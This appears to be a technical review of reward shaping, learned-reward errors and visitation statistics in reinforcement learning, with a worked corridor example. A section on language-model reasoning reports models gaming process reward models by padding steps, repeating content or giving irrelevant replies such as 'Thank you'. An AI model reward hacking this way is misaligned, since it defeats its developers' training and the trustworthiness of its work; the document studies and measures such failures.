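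Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same rule to explain why adding a constant to every reward is harmless in an endless task but not in one that ends. Potential-based shaping adds a constant $c$ per step if every state has the potential $-c/(1-\gamma)$. When the episode ends, the potential has to rise to zero, so the last step must add a reward of $c/(1-\gamma)$. In the corridor, a constant of 0.05 makes this final reward 5. Without it, the agent loses reward by finishing. Preferences between clips of equal length don't determine this constant. In adversarial imitation, the absorbing state that Kostrikov and colleagues added serves the same purpose as the final reward, because it lets the reward continue after the task ends.

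### Value as a reward and value as a potential

A reward model that has learned the value function can trap the agent, but the same numbers are safe as potentials. With $\Phi = V^*$, the expected shaped reward for an action is

$$R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^*(s')] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a)$$

This is the optimal advantage, which Knox and colleagues found to be a safe reward when it is exact. From cell 4, stepping right gives 0, waiting gives −0.0098 and stepping left gives −0.0195. The agent can see which action is best without waiting for the goal's reward.

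The change also removes the trap in Marklund and colleagues' three-state task, which no constant could remove. With their values, the agent gains 18.6 for moving from the common state to the middle state, gains 1.2 for moving on to the goal, and loses 19.8 when it returns to the common state, so each round adds up to zero. An agent that stays in the middle state collects the 18.6 only once, which doesn't affect its average over an endless run, so always moving is the best policy again.

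The learned values don't have to be accurate, because the telescoping sum works for any potentials, even badly wrong ones. Yang and colleagues' progress score was spuriously high in parts of a maze. If such a score is used as a potential instead of a reward, those places may still attract the agent early in training, but the agent loses the gain when it leaves or gradually while it stays. A function that approximates the advantage directly lacks this protection, which is why Knox and colleagues' agents could get caught in loops.

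However, shaping provides no goal of its own. If the designer has only the learned value function and rewards the agent only with differences in potential, every policy has the same return, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the reward gives no basis for choosing among them. Müller and Kudenko likewise note that the incentive to end in a goal state has to come from the original reward, because potential-based shaping can't create it. So a designer who wants to use value as a potential also needs a trustworthy signal of success, or a method such as Marklund and Van Roy's that estimates reward and value separately.

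Hlynsson and Wiskott built a system of this kind for tasks that give a reward only at a single goal. A network learns from runs of a randomly acting agent to predict the discounted reward over the next 64 steps, and this prediction becomes the potential. The potential's weight shrinks during training. The extra reward helped most clearly in the test environment with the most states, where an unaided agent would have had the hardest search. Because the network learns from actual rewards, the experiment doesn't show how well values learned from people's preferences would work as the potential.

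### What shaping cannot repair

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policies of the reward the designer starts with, so if that reward is wrong, shaping preserves the wrong policies. In the corridor, adding shaping with any potential to the learned reward subtracts $\Phi(s_0)$ from both the return of 4.80 for staying in cell 4 and the return of 0.99 for finishing, so staying remains better by 3.81.

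Even the best possible potential does not stop the agent from waiting in cell 4. With the true value function as $\Phi$, shaping subtracts 0.0098 for each step the agent waits there, but the learned reward adds 0.05, so the agent still gains 0.0402 per step. These gains add up to 4.02, while leaving for the goal yields 0.05 in total. The potential also rises steadily from cell 0 onwards, so it leads the agent straight to cell 4, which an agent without shaping might have taken longer to find.

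This is also why shaping would not have helped the boat. A potential that rises along the course changes the totals for circling and racing by the same amount, so circling still has the higher total. The designer would have to replace the game's score with a reward for finishing, and could then use potentials to reward progress. Ng and colleagues tested potentials in a similar task, where an agent in a grid must pick up numbered flags in order before going to the goal. As Klassen describes it, the state records which flags the agent has collected, and the potential depends on how many it has. If $t$ is the estimated number of steps from start to goal, the potential is $-0.9t$ with no flags and $-0.1t$ with four. The agent can't be rewarded twice for the same flag, because returning to a flag it already holds doesn't raise the potential.

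Shaping sometimes frees an agent that has stalled under a correct reward. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for several common algorithms, an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial estimates of $Q$ include the potentials. Shaping is therefore a first guess about which states are promising, and the agent corrects it as it learns. Shaping has no effect on policy gradient methods that use exact gradients, because it subtracts the same $\Phi(s_0)$ from the return of every policy and so leaves the gradient unchanged. The very slow escapes that theorists have proved for these methods would be just as slow with shaping. Shaping helps agents that have to estimate returns from limited experience, because it gives them evidence about distant rewards sooner.

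A poor choice of potential can even cause a stall. Suppose cell 5 has a potential of 2 and every other cell has 0. Moving from cell 5 to the goal brings a shaping penalty of 2 and a task reward of 1, so an agent that has just started learning may prefer to stay in cell 5. The best policy is still to finish, and the agent will find it if it trains for long enough, but until then its visits look like those of a trapped agent. Müller and Kudenko show that when a task gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, potentials must lie within a range of 1 to encourage the right behavior from the start.

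They also found that good potentials can fail to help because of the agent's initial estimates. In a 25-by-25 grid, they used the true value function as the potential. With initial estimates of zero, the agent quickly found the way across. With estimates of 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. If all the estimates start too high, the agent has to try every action before it recognises the good one. If they start too low, it can fix on a poor action it happened to try early.

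### Remedies that change the reward or the search

According to Gupta and colleagues, practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping. Most design rewards by hand, often extensively, and accept that the result may favour the wrong policy. Several other methods limit this harm without requiring the bonuses to cancel exactly.

One way to stop an agent from repeating a cycle to collect bonuses is to give each bonus only once per episode. Mirchandani and colleagues did this in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, where they trained agents on tasks such as putting a red ball next to a green key. A classifier detects when the agent has completed a simpler instruction, such as going to the red ball, and the agent receives a bonus if a second network classifies that instruction as relevant to the task. The second network learns this during training from successful runs. The researchers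 limited each simpler instruction to one bonus per episode specifically to prevent cycles like the bicycle's. Their agents needed much less experience than agents without the bonuses. The limit also reduces the harm from the classifier's false positives, since a state it wrongly accepts can earn the bonus only once per episode.

When a run succeeds, the algorithm subtracts the bonuses from the final reward, adjusted for discounting, so the run has exactly its original return. A failed run keeps its bonuses, so they must not be too large. In the corridor, an agent that has collected a bonus in cell 4 loses it by reaching the goal, so it will finish only if the bonus is below 0.98. That limit is still about a hundred times the 0.0099 that traps an agent when cell 4 gives a reward at every step. Without the subtraction, a one-time bonus can never make the agent stay, because there is nothing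 more to collect, but it can lead the agent to take detours. If collecting a bonus takes two extra steps, the delay reduces the goal's value by about 2%, so any bonus above roughly 0.02 justifies the detour.

Bonuses can also fade with repeated visits. Gupta and colleagues give the agent an exploration bonus roughly proportional to $\tilde V/\sqrt{n}$, where $\tilde V$ is the designer's rough estimate of the value function and $n$ counts the visits to that state and action. If the 0.05 in cell 4 faded at this rate, it would fall below the trapping threshold after 26 visits. Gupta and colleagues also cap the agent's own estimate of each state's value at a fixed multiple of $\tilde V$, so the agent can ignore regions that the designer considers worthless. They prove that this reduces the experience the agent needs if the true value never exceeds that multiple of $\tilde V$.

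A different problem arises when the reward is the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal. If there is a wall in the way, the agent can get stuck next to it, since every route around the wall first leads further from the goal. This is usually a stall. At $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting forever at a distance of 2 costs 200, while a detour of 20 steps at a distance of 6 costs about 110. But the agent sees only that each step away from the wall makes things worse. Hlynsson and Wiskott describe a remedy by Trott and colleagues (2019), which marks such places as *anti-goals* and rewards the agent for moving away from them:

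$$\min\big[0,\; -d(s', g) + d(s, \bar g)\big]$$

Here $d$ is distance, $g$ is the goal and $\bar g$ is the anti-goal. If the anti-goal is the spot by the wall, waiting there still gives a reward of −2. A place on the detour that is 6 from the goal and 5 from the anti-goal now gives −1 instead of −6, so the agent has a reason to leave. However, the designer has to know where the agent gets stuck, and Hlynsson and Wiskott warn that each anti-goal may create new places where it gets stuck. For example, the reward is never more than 0, so it is 0 everywhere that is at least as far from the anti-goal as from the goal, and the agent gets no guidance there. They recommend measuring distance by the number of actions the agent needs, which takes walls into account.

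None of these methods detects a reward that marks the wrong state. Someone has to look at what the agent does to find that error. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, and in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, fresh labels corrected errors that the agent could exploit when the reward model was frozen. In the corridor, a person who sees the agent waiting in cell 4 can stop it by subtracting 0.05 from the reward there. If cell 3 has the same error, the agent will wait there next, and the person will have to correct the reward again.

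Correcting the reward too strongly can cause a new failure. Cell 4 is on the only route to the goal. If the corrected reward there is −1 per step, passing through lowers the return from the start by 0.96 and reaching the goal raises it by only 0.94, so the best policy is to stay away from cell 4. Penalising waiting in the cell, rather than being there at all, avoids this. The people giving feedback would have to say which of the two they object to, and a label on a whole clip doesn't contain that information.

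### Repeated steps in language-model reasoning

Language models trained to solve math problems can have the same problem. Rewarding only correct final answers gives sparse feedback, so some researchers also use a *process reward model*, a network that scores each step of the reasoning. If training adds up these scores, a model can get more reward by writing more steps. Suppose each acceptable step scores 0.9 and a correct answer adds 1. A correct solution in five steps gets 5.5, while twenty acceptable steps followed by a wrong answer get 18.

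*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models do exploit this by repeating unnecessary steps, and proposes two corrections. *Clip* caps every score at a threshold and subtracts the threshold, so most steps earn 0 and poor ones earn less. In the example, a threshold of 0.9 leaves the correct solution with 1 and the padded one with 0. Clip may also encourage a model to write fewer steps, because no step can earn more than 0 and some earn less. *Delta* replaces each score with the difference between the scores of two neighbouring steps and drops the reward for the last step. The differences telescope, as they do in the shaping theorem, so repetition adds nothing to the total. Delta is not quite potential-based shaping, because a score at one end of the chain can remain in the total, and the model influences that score by what it writes.

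Surveys suggest that the problem is common and takes both forms. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes models that write many correct but unnecessary steps, or very few steps, without getting more answers right. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (February 2026) still listed meaningless repetition and reasoning without solving among the usual forms of reward hacking.

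*Stop Summation*, whose models learned to produce thinking steps instead of solving the problem, replaces the sum of step scores with their minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the response's lowest score as its return, and later steps get zero. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Using the minimum changes the objective, so the shaping theorem does not apply, and a response is scored by its weakest step. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter mathematical language model, training on summed scores collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. *Stop Summation* reports an average of 49.3% with the minimum, slightly better than the 48.3% from rewarding correct answers alone.

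The minimum only delayed reward hacking, which returned at about step 270. The model had learned to give irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score doesn't account for the missing solution. If a reply has only one step and that step scores highly, its minimum is also high. Like the reward in cell 4, this is an error in the score itself, and neither a minimum nor a telescoping sum removes it. Checking the final answers for a tenth of the problems, about 800 out of 8,000, did help. Training then remained stable, and average accuracy rose to 53.3%.

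Checked answers did not prevent every collapse, however. In another run, with a different 7-billion-parameter model and process rewards twice as large, training went well for 360 steps. Then some long, highly repetitive responses happened to end in correct answers, and the answer checker accepted them. Within five updates the model had learned to repeat itself, and both its reward and its accuracy fell sharply. The researchers tried giving such responses a reward of 0, but this hardly helped, because the model repeated content in ways their test did not detect.

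## How are state visits measured, and what pattern reveals a trap?

Anyone who watches the corridor agent for a minute can see that it has stopped in cell 4. Nobody can watch thousands of runs of a robot or a traffic simulator, so engineers record where the agent goes and summarise the records. The procedure has five steps:

1. Stop training and run the policy from its usual starting states, until each run finishes or reaches a time limit.
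2. At every step, record the run, the state, the action and the learned reward.
3. Count how often the policy is in each state, or estimate this if there are too many states to count.
4. Choose a comparison, such as demonstrations of the task.
5. Set each state's visits beside the learned reward that the agent collected there.

### Counting visits

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, wanted agents to explore their surroundings as evenly as possible, so they needed a way to measure visits. They run the policy $m$ times for $T$ steps each. For each step $t$, they calculate $\hat P_t(s)$, the fraction of runs that are in state $s$ at that step. The estimated share of time in $s$ is then

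$$\hat d_\pi(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^{T}} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, \hat P_t(s)$$

The fraction in front makes the shares add up to 1, so they estimate the normalized occupancy measure. A plain count weights every step equally, so the share is the number of steps in $s$ divided by the number of steps recorded.

Hazan and colleagues prove a bound on how many runs are enough. For the corridor, about 950,000 runs of 528 steps are enough to estimate every cell's visitation to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. This number is very cautious because the proof controls the error for every state at every step. For the plain share of a single state, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the same accuracy with 738 independent runs. Steps within one run are not independent, since an agent in cell 4 at step 50 will almost certainly be there at step 51. One very long run may therefore reveal less than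 a few hundred shorter ones. The runs can't be too short, though, because the trapped agent and a successful one visit the same cells up to step 4 and differ only after that.

Discounted and plain shares measure slightly different things. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) proves that the discounted shares equal the long-run plain shares of a process that jumps back to the start with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step. The process restarts every 100 steps on average with $\gamma = 0.99$, and every 10 steps with $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that reaches cell 4 and stays there forever has a discounted share of 96% in that cell with $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 66% with $\gamma = 0.9$, although its behaviour is identical. The effect is often small. In an engine-replacement problem from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*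 (2026), the best policy has a working engine 66.7% of the time by plain count and 69.0% with discounting, which gives more weight to the starting state.

State visits can be counted with or without discounting. Discounted counts explain the agent's return, which is the sum of rewards weighted by those counts, but plain counts are usually better for finding a place where an agent lingers because they describe what it does. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents encounter states according to the undiscounted distribution when they act, and that many successful training algorithms drop the discount when they weight states, even though the theory calls for it.

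### Training logs, restarts and time limits

It is better to record the final policy's visits separately than to use a log of the whole training run, because the log mixes the visits of many policies. As Hazan and colleagues note, the visits of a mixture are the weighted average of the visits of its members. Suppose the corridor agent spreads its first 900,000 training steps evenly over the seven cells and spends 96% of the last 100,000 in cell 4. Cell 4's share of the whole log is only 22%, so the trap hardly shows. An agent can also get stuck early and then escape, leaving a high visit count in the log that doesn't reflect the final policy. Training also adds random actions for exploration, which can knock an agent out of a trap that would hold it after deployment. If the history matters, it is worth recording a few earlier versions separately too.

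Huang (2020) proves in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that, under repeated restarts, a state's long-run share of time equals its average visits per episode divided by the average episode length. Long episodes therefore count for more in this share. Suppose half of a policy's episodes get trapped in cell 4 and last 100 steps each, while the other half finish in seven recorded steps. Cell 4 then takes up 91% of all steps. Calculating its share of each episode and averaging those shares gives 55% instead.

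The goal looks even less important on a map of visits. *Temporal plannability by variance of the episode length* observes that in tasks that run from start to goal, the agent visits each terminal state at most once per episode. In the pooled records of this half-successful policy, the goal accounts for under 1% of the steps. Counting the episodes that reach the goal is therefore a better way to find the success rate than reading it off the map.

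Programs can also differ in how they treat the time after the agent reaches the goal. *Maximum Entropy Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that its definition of discounted visits suits only endless episodes and needs extra terms for the chance that an episode ends. In the corridor, a successful run has 6.79 of its 100 units of discounted occupancy in the seven cells and the other 93.21 in the terminal state. If a program leaves out the terminal state, the seven cells appear almost equally visited. If it instead keeps recording the agent at the goal until step 99, the goal cell gets 94% of the visits, much as if the agent were trapped there.

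The time limit affects the share of time an agent spends in each state. The trapped agent spends 80% of its time in cell 4 with a limit of 20 steps, and 99.6% with a limit of 1,000. Removing the limit wouldn't help, because Huang's result requires a finite average episode length and the trapped agent never finishes. He also points out that average episode length can change by orders of magnitude during training, so a state's share can change between two versions of an agent even if the number of visits to it per episode stays the same. Comparisons should use the same time limit and report visits per episode as well as shares.

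### When there are too many states to count

A camera image almost never repeats exactly, so every image would be counted once. The simplest remedy is to group similar states. Hazan and colleagues used a grid of 10 by 9 bins for a simulated car described by two numbers. Their simulated walking robot, Ant, is described by 29 numbers. They kept its two coordinates on the floor, compressed the other 27 numbers into five random combinations, and divided each of the seven results into 15 or 16 intervals, which still makes about 194 million bins. They estimated visits from ten runs of 10,000 steps, so at least 99.9% of the bins had to be empty, however the robot behaved.

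Coarser groups of states accumulate visits faster but can hide the difference that matters. A map of floor positions shows a robot waiting at a door in the same place whether or not it has the key. The groups should at least separate states at different stages of the task.

A density model avoids fixed bins by learning a smooth function of the state. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that can calculate a probability density for any state, and fits it to undiscounted visits. A density is a probability per unit of state space, so its value depends on the units. Measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres divides the density by 100 for each coordinate. The ratio of two policies' densities doesn't depend on the units, because they cancel.

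A classifier can estimate that ratio directly. Laidlaw and colleagues collect steps from the trained policy $\pi$ and from a trusted *base policy*, and train a network $d$ to tell them apart by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\log(1+e^{-d(s,a)})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{base}}}\big[\log(1+e^{d(s,a)})\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is each policy's rescaled occupancy measure. The first term favours high outputs on the trained policy's steps, and the second favours low outputs on the base policy's. Take a state-action pair that makes up a share $p$ of the trained policy's visits and a share $q$ of the base policy's. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives $e^{d} = p/q$, so the ideal output is

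$$d^*(s,a) = \log \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}$$

An output of 0 means both policies visit the pair equally often, and an output of 2 means the trained policy visits it about 7.4 times as often. The discriminator in adversarial imitation learns the same ratio in another form.

The base policy should represent behaviour that the designer understands. For a simulator in which a few automated cars help regulate traffic, Laidlaw and colleagues use a model of human driving. When the cars were trained to raise the average speed, they learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Human drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely, so those states have a high ratio. Comparing states rather than actions matters because similar actions can lead to very different states. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy took patients'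 glucose far outside the healthy range.

### Where the classifier's estimate fails

A classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still estimate the ratio badly. If the two policies visit completely different places, even a crude boundary separates them, and the loss is close to zero whether the network estimates a ratio of a thousand or a billion. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density chasm. They measure the gap by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio over the first policy's visits, in nats. In their experiments, estimates became unreliable above about 20 nats. One example compares a very narrow distribution with a broad one, much like the visits of a trapped agent and those of an agent that moves around. With 10,000 samples the estimate was still far off, and the error fell only logarithmically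 with sample size.

Estimates can also fail below 20 nats, however. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) found clearly inaccurate estimates for two round clouds of points centred at (0, 0) and (3, 3), which works out at a divergence of only 9 nats. It proposes estimating the ratio between learned features of the data instead. Rhodes and colleagues build a chain of intermediate data sets, estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbours, and multiply the results. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that this can cause large errors, because each classifier in the chain is trained on its own two data sets but then applied to points from elsewhere. Rhodes and colleagues had considered this mismatch and did not find it harmful in their experiments. But according to *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024), the chain still fails to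 learn the distribution of images more complicated than handwritten digits. For agents that see through a camera, the exact ratio deserves little trust, though a high output can still point to images worth looking at.

The classifier also needs enough training. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original implementation of Laidlaw and colleagues' method updated the classifier too few times to produce accurate ratios. The true ratio is infinite for a pair that the base policy never visits, but an undertrained classifier may estimate a modest one. Liu and colleagues report the share of a policy's visits that fall on such pairs, which is a useful warning sign. This share was zero in their pandemic and glucose simulators, but they acknowledge that the classifier may have missed rare events.

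They also prove that the average error in the ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, apart from a fixed remainder, so halving the shrinking part takes 16 times as much data. Because the error is averaged over the base policy's visits, the guarantee is weakest for states that the base policy rarely enters, which may well include a trap.

### The corridor over 100 steps

In the corridor, we can count visits exactly. The trapped agent spends one step in each of cells 0 to 3 and the remaining 96 steps in cell 4. A successful run visits each cell once and ends after seven recorded steps. The rewards here are plain sums.

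| Cell | Trapped run: steps | Trapped run: learned reward | Successful run: steps | Successful run: learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3, each | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 96 | 4.80 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 (goal) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Total | 100 | 4.80 | 7 | 1.05 |

The statistics below summarise such a table. Their values are for cell 4, except for the entropy, which describes a whole run. The visit ratio uses the successful run as its comparison.

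| Statistic | Definition | Trapped run | Successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time | Steps in the state, divided by all steps | 96% | 14% |
| Length of stay | Steps from arriving in the state to leaving it | 96 | 1 |
| Return rate | Fraction of departures after which the agent comes back in the same run | never leaves | 0 |
| Visit entropy | How evenly the steps spread over the states | 0.22 nats | 1.95 nats |
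| Share of learned return | Learned reward from the state, divided by the total | 100% | 5% |
| Visit ratio | Share of time, divided by the comparison's share | 6.7 | 1 |

Length of stay and return rate distinguish an agent that stays in a state from one that repeatedly leaves and returns, but share of time does not. According to Huang's analysis, this is because a state's share, with restarts, is 1 divided by the average number of steps between visits. An agent that sits still has a gap of one step almost every time. If it paced between cells 3 and 4 instead, it would spend 48 of the 100 steps in cell 4, never stay longer than one step, and return after 47 of its 48 departures. The return rate reveals this loop, but a search for long stays would miss it.

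The entropy of the visits is

$$H = -\sum_s d(s) \ln d(s)$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of time in state $s$. For the trapped run, cell 4 contributes $-0.96 \ln 0.96 = 0.04$ and the four cells before it contribute $-0.01 \ln 0.01 = 0.046$ each, for a total of 0.22. The maximum for seven cells is $\ln 7 = 1.95$, which the successful run reaches because it visits every cell equally often. *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (2023) calculates entropy within a single run, and this is the safer choice for finding traps. If an agent gets stuck in a different corner of a room each time, every run has low entropy, but the pooled visits cover all four corners and look more even.

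The share of learned return connects the visits to the reward:

$$c(s) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s)\,\hat R(s)}{\sum_{s'} \rho_\pi(s')\,\hat R(s')}$$

With discounting, the trapped agent's learned return over 100 steps is 2.97 instead of 4.80, but all of it still comes from cell 4. In the successful run, 95% comes from the goal. The calculation should use exactly the reward the agent trained on. Adding a large constant to the reward at every step pulls each state's share of the return towards its share of time, so the statistic adds no information beyond time spent. If some rewards are negative, the percentages can exceed 100 or fall below zero, so the amounts themselves are easier to interpret.

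An agent caught in a trap rarely reaches the goal, spends most of its time in a non-goal state or a small loop, collects most of its learned return there, and visits it much more often than a competent performer does. An agent that has merely stalled would show the same pattern.

### Why a heat map alone misleads

Researchers often draw visits as a *heat map*, a plan of the environment in which brighter places have more visits. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state task, a heat map would show one bright state even under the best policy, which spends 98% of its time in the common state. The entropy of its visits is only 0.11 nats, half that of the trapped corridor agent. But about 95% of the learned return comes from the goal and none from the common state.

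A place where the agent has to wait can look just as suspicious as a trap. Suppose a door between cells 3 and 4 opens only at step 90. A good agent then stays in cell 3 for 88 of its 94 steps, or 94% of the time. Its length of stay and share of time there are almost the same as the trapped agent's in cell 4. But a person demonstrating the task would have to wait too, so the visit ratio for cell 3 is 1.

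Agents can also get stuck under a correct reward. Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a small grid world to collect lettuce and carrots and combine them into a salad, with a reward only for completing the task. Agents trained without restarts often got stuck in corners or in areas with no ingredients, and the heat map of their visits shows bright corners. They solved none of the test tasks, compared with 12% for agents trained with restarts. The stuck agents rarely received any reward, so bright corners on a heat map don't by themselves show that the reward favours corners.

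## What have visitation records shown in experiments?

Records of where an agent goes are easier to interpret alongside a record of where its reward came from. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), Huang, Liu and colleagues mapped both, though for different agents. They were studying why agents that follow written instructions often learn badly from vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on images or videos paired with text.

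### Why similarity rewards the wrong behaviour

A vision-language model $E$ turns a clip of behaviour $\tau$ and an instruction $l$ into two vectors, or lists of numbers. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$r = \frac{E(\tau)\cdot E(l)}{\|E(\tau)\|\,\|E(l)\|}$$

The similarity between the two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Behaviour therefore earns reward for sharing content with the instruction, even if it doesn't carry it out.

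Suppose a very simple model gave each part of a task its own vector and added them up. "Pick up the tool, then fix the machine" becomes $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ have length 1 and are at right angles. An agent that only picks up the tool produces $a$ and scores 0.71. An agent that does both in the wrong order produces $b + a$, which is the same vector, so it scores 1. A clip played backwards also scores 1 because it contains the same frames. If "do not" adds a third vector of length 0.3, an agent that does what the instruction forbids scores 0.98.

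Real networks do more than add, but Huang and colleagues found the same weaknesses in them. They took matching pairs of clip and instruction and altered one of the two so that they no longer matched, for example by reversing the frames, negating the instruction, swapping the order of two joined tasks or cutting one of them off. The scores should have dropped but stayed high, even though the researchers had fine-tuned the models on expert runs and included similar mismatched pairs as negative examples.

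### Where the agents collected reward

They then trained agents in three games: Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter, and a Minigrid task in which the agent must touch objects in a given order. One reward model, Pixl2R, scored only the current image, and the other, ELLM-, scored a stretch of recent behaviour. The agents worked through a list of instructions. In each episode, an agent could receive a reward of up to 2.0 for an instruction before moving on to the next, so it could not collect reward for the same instruction indefinitely.

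The camera in Montezuma's Revenge is fixed, so the researchers could mark where agents received reward on a picture of the room. The marks covered large areas instead of a few goal positions, and agents received reward even for falling off cliffs. A place is marked only if the agent goes there and the model rewards it there, so the map shows errors that affect this agent but omits errors in places it hasn't visited.

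For games without a fixed view, they measured how many steps separated each reward from the moment the agent reached the goal state. A positive offset means the reward came too early and is a false positive. A negative offset means the agent had reached the goal but the model had failed to detect it. Minigrid produced many offsets of both kinds, probably because its abstract shapes look nothing like the models' training images. The measure seems to require a run that reaches the goal, in which case a fully trapped agent would have no offset to plot.

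These problems occurred even though the reward models did well in tests. In Crafter, both models had a reported precision of about 98%, meaning that only 2% of the behaviour they accepted was wrong. That figure may be too high. The same table gives F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of successes recognised, and these would imply a precision of 76% for ELLM- and 62% for Pixl2R. Huang and colleagues attribute the remaining problems to situations that the agents reach in training but that were missing from the test data.

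The agents' scores combine their success rates on all the subtasks. On average, agents scored 49% lower with Pixl2R and 41% lower with ELLM- than an agent whose only extra reward was a bonus for seeing new things. In every game, they also scored lower than an agent with no extra reward. False positives are not the only possible cause, however. The fixed list of instructions hindered agents in Crafter because it did not cover emergencies such as a zombie attack. In Montezuma's Revenge the differences were tiny, and in Minigrid the models also missed many real successes.

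### False positives against false negatives

To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers replaced the vision-language model with a simulated reward they could corrupt. One version removed the reward from a given percentage of the subgoals. The other kept every subgoal's reward and added false positives, which were one-time rewards of 0.1 at locations covering the same percentage of the map. The false positives lowered the final score more than the missing rewards did. But a map has far more locations than subgoals, so the same percentage produces more false positives than missing rewards.

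An earlier experiment has the same difficulty. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target, with a reward of 1 at the target and −1 elsewhere. They flipped some of the rewards at random. The arm still learned when they flipped a very large share of the positive rewards, but its performance fell sharply as they flipped more of the negative ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps are at the target. Flipping 10% of the positive rewards removes 2 and leaves 18 correct ones. Flipping 10% of the negative rewards adds 98 false positives to the 20 correct ones, so 83% of the positive rewards are wrong.

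Nor does random flipping create a trap. If each reward flips independently with probability $p$, the average rewards are

$$\text{false positives: } 1 \text{ and } -1+2p \qquad\qquad \text{false negatives: } 1-2p \text{ and } -1$$

at the target and elsewhere. Either way, the gap between them shrinks from 2 to $2(1-p)$, and the remaining change is a constant, which is harmless in episodes of fixed length. The best policy is still to reach the target. The experiment shows that noisy rewards slow learning down, and that noise on the many non-goal steps slows it more.

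Errors tied to particular states are more dangerous. Lin and colleagues also trained agents on rewards computed from learned image representations, and report that agents exploited states that gave high reward even though the goal was not achieved. On a task where a robot had to push a rope into a given shape, none of these agents learned to perform reasonably well. The published curves, from two runs per experiment, show only how far the agents ended up from the goal, so the exploitation is the researchers' interpretation, not a measurement.

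A theoretical argument also supports the asymmetry. Huang and colleagues treat the reward model as a guess $h(s)$ at the value of each state and use a bound by Cheng and colleagues (2021) on the harm that a wrong guess can do. The bound adds up underestimates over the states that the best policy would visit and overestimates over the states that the agent visits. An agent tends to go where the guess is high, so overestimates attract more visits, which can increase the second sum. This explains how false positives could reinforce themselves, though a larger bound doesn't prove that learning will be slower.

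### Visit maps in Montezuma's Revenge

The most informative visit maps come from another simulated experiment in the same paper, in which agents had to get through three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and leave by a particular door. The learning score in the table is the area under the curve of total reward, so agents that learn sooner score higher.

| Extra reward | Runs that reached the exit | Learning score |
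|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | all failed |
| Exploration bonus | 100% | 0.550 |
| Accurate reward for each instruction | 100% | 0.287 |
| Exploration bonus and accurate reward | 100% | 0.608 |
| Exploration bonus and accurate reward, plus small rewards near each target | 73% | 0.183 |
| Exploration bonus and reward for instructions in any order | 17% | 0.051 |

The exploration bonus worked better alone than with either faulty reward. It also beat the accurate instructions, because the agent found a shortcut. The map shows that the agent jumped straight to a rope instead of taking the ladder and conveyor belt that the instructions described.

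Small rewards near each target cut the agent's success rate from 100% to 73%. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference between its visit map and the map for the accurate reward, except that the agent visited dead ends, such as the bottom of a cliff, more often. Someone with only the two maps could easily have missed the fault in the reward.

The visitation record was much clearer for the agent that could collect rewards in any order. It kept trying to follow the last instruction, "walk left to the door", although the door was locked and it had no key. Completing the full sequence still gave the highest total reward, so in theory the agent could eventually have learned to finish. This suggests that its learning had stalled on behavior that was not optimal under the reward function.

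### Paying the reward only once

Huang and colleagues propose giving a reward of 1 when the similarity first exceeds a threshold, then moving on to the next instruction. They set the threshold so that about 90% of known correct pairs pass. A second version also subtracts the share of steps in the previous policy's runs at which the reward model marked the instruction as fulfilled. If that share was 40%, the reward is 0.6. This works like an automatic visit count, because it removes most of the reward from a signal that fires wherever the agent goes.

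In the table, the first number in each pair is for Pixl2R and the second for ELLM-.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 / 0.150 | 12.4 / 19.4 | 9.4 / 10.8 |
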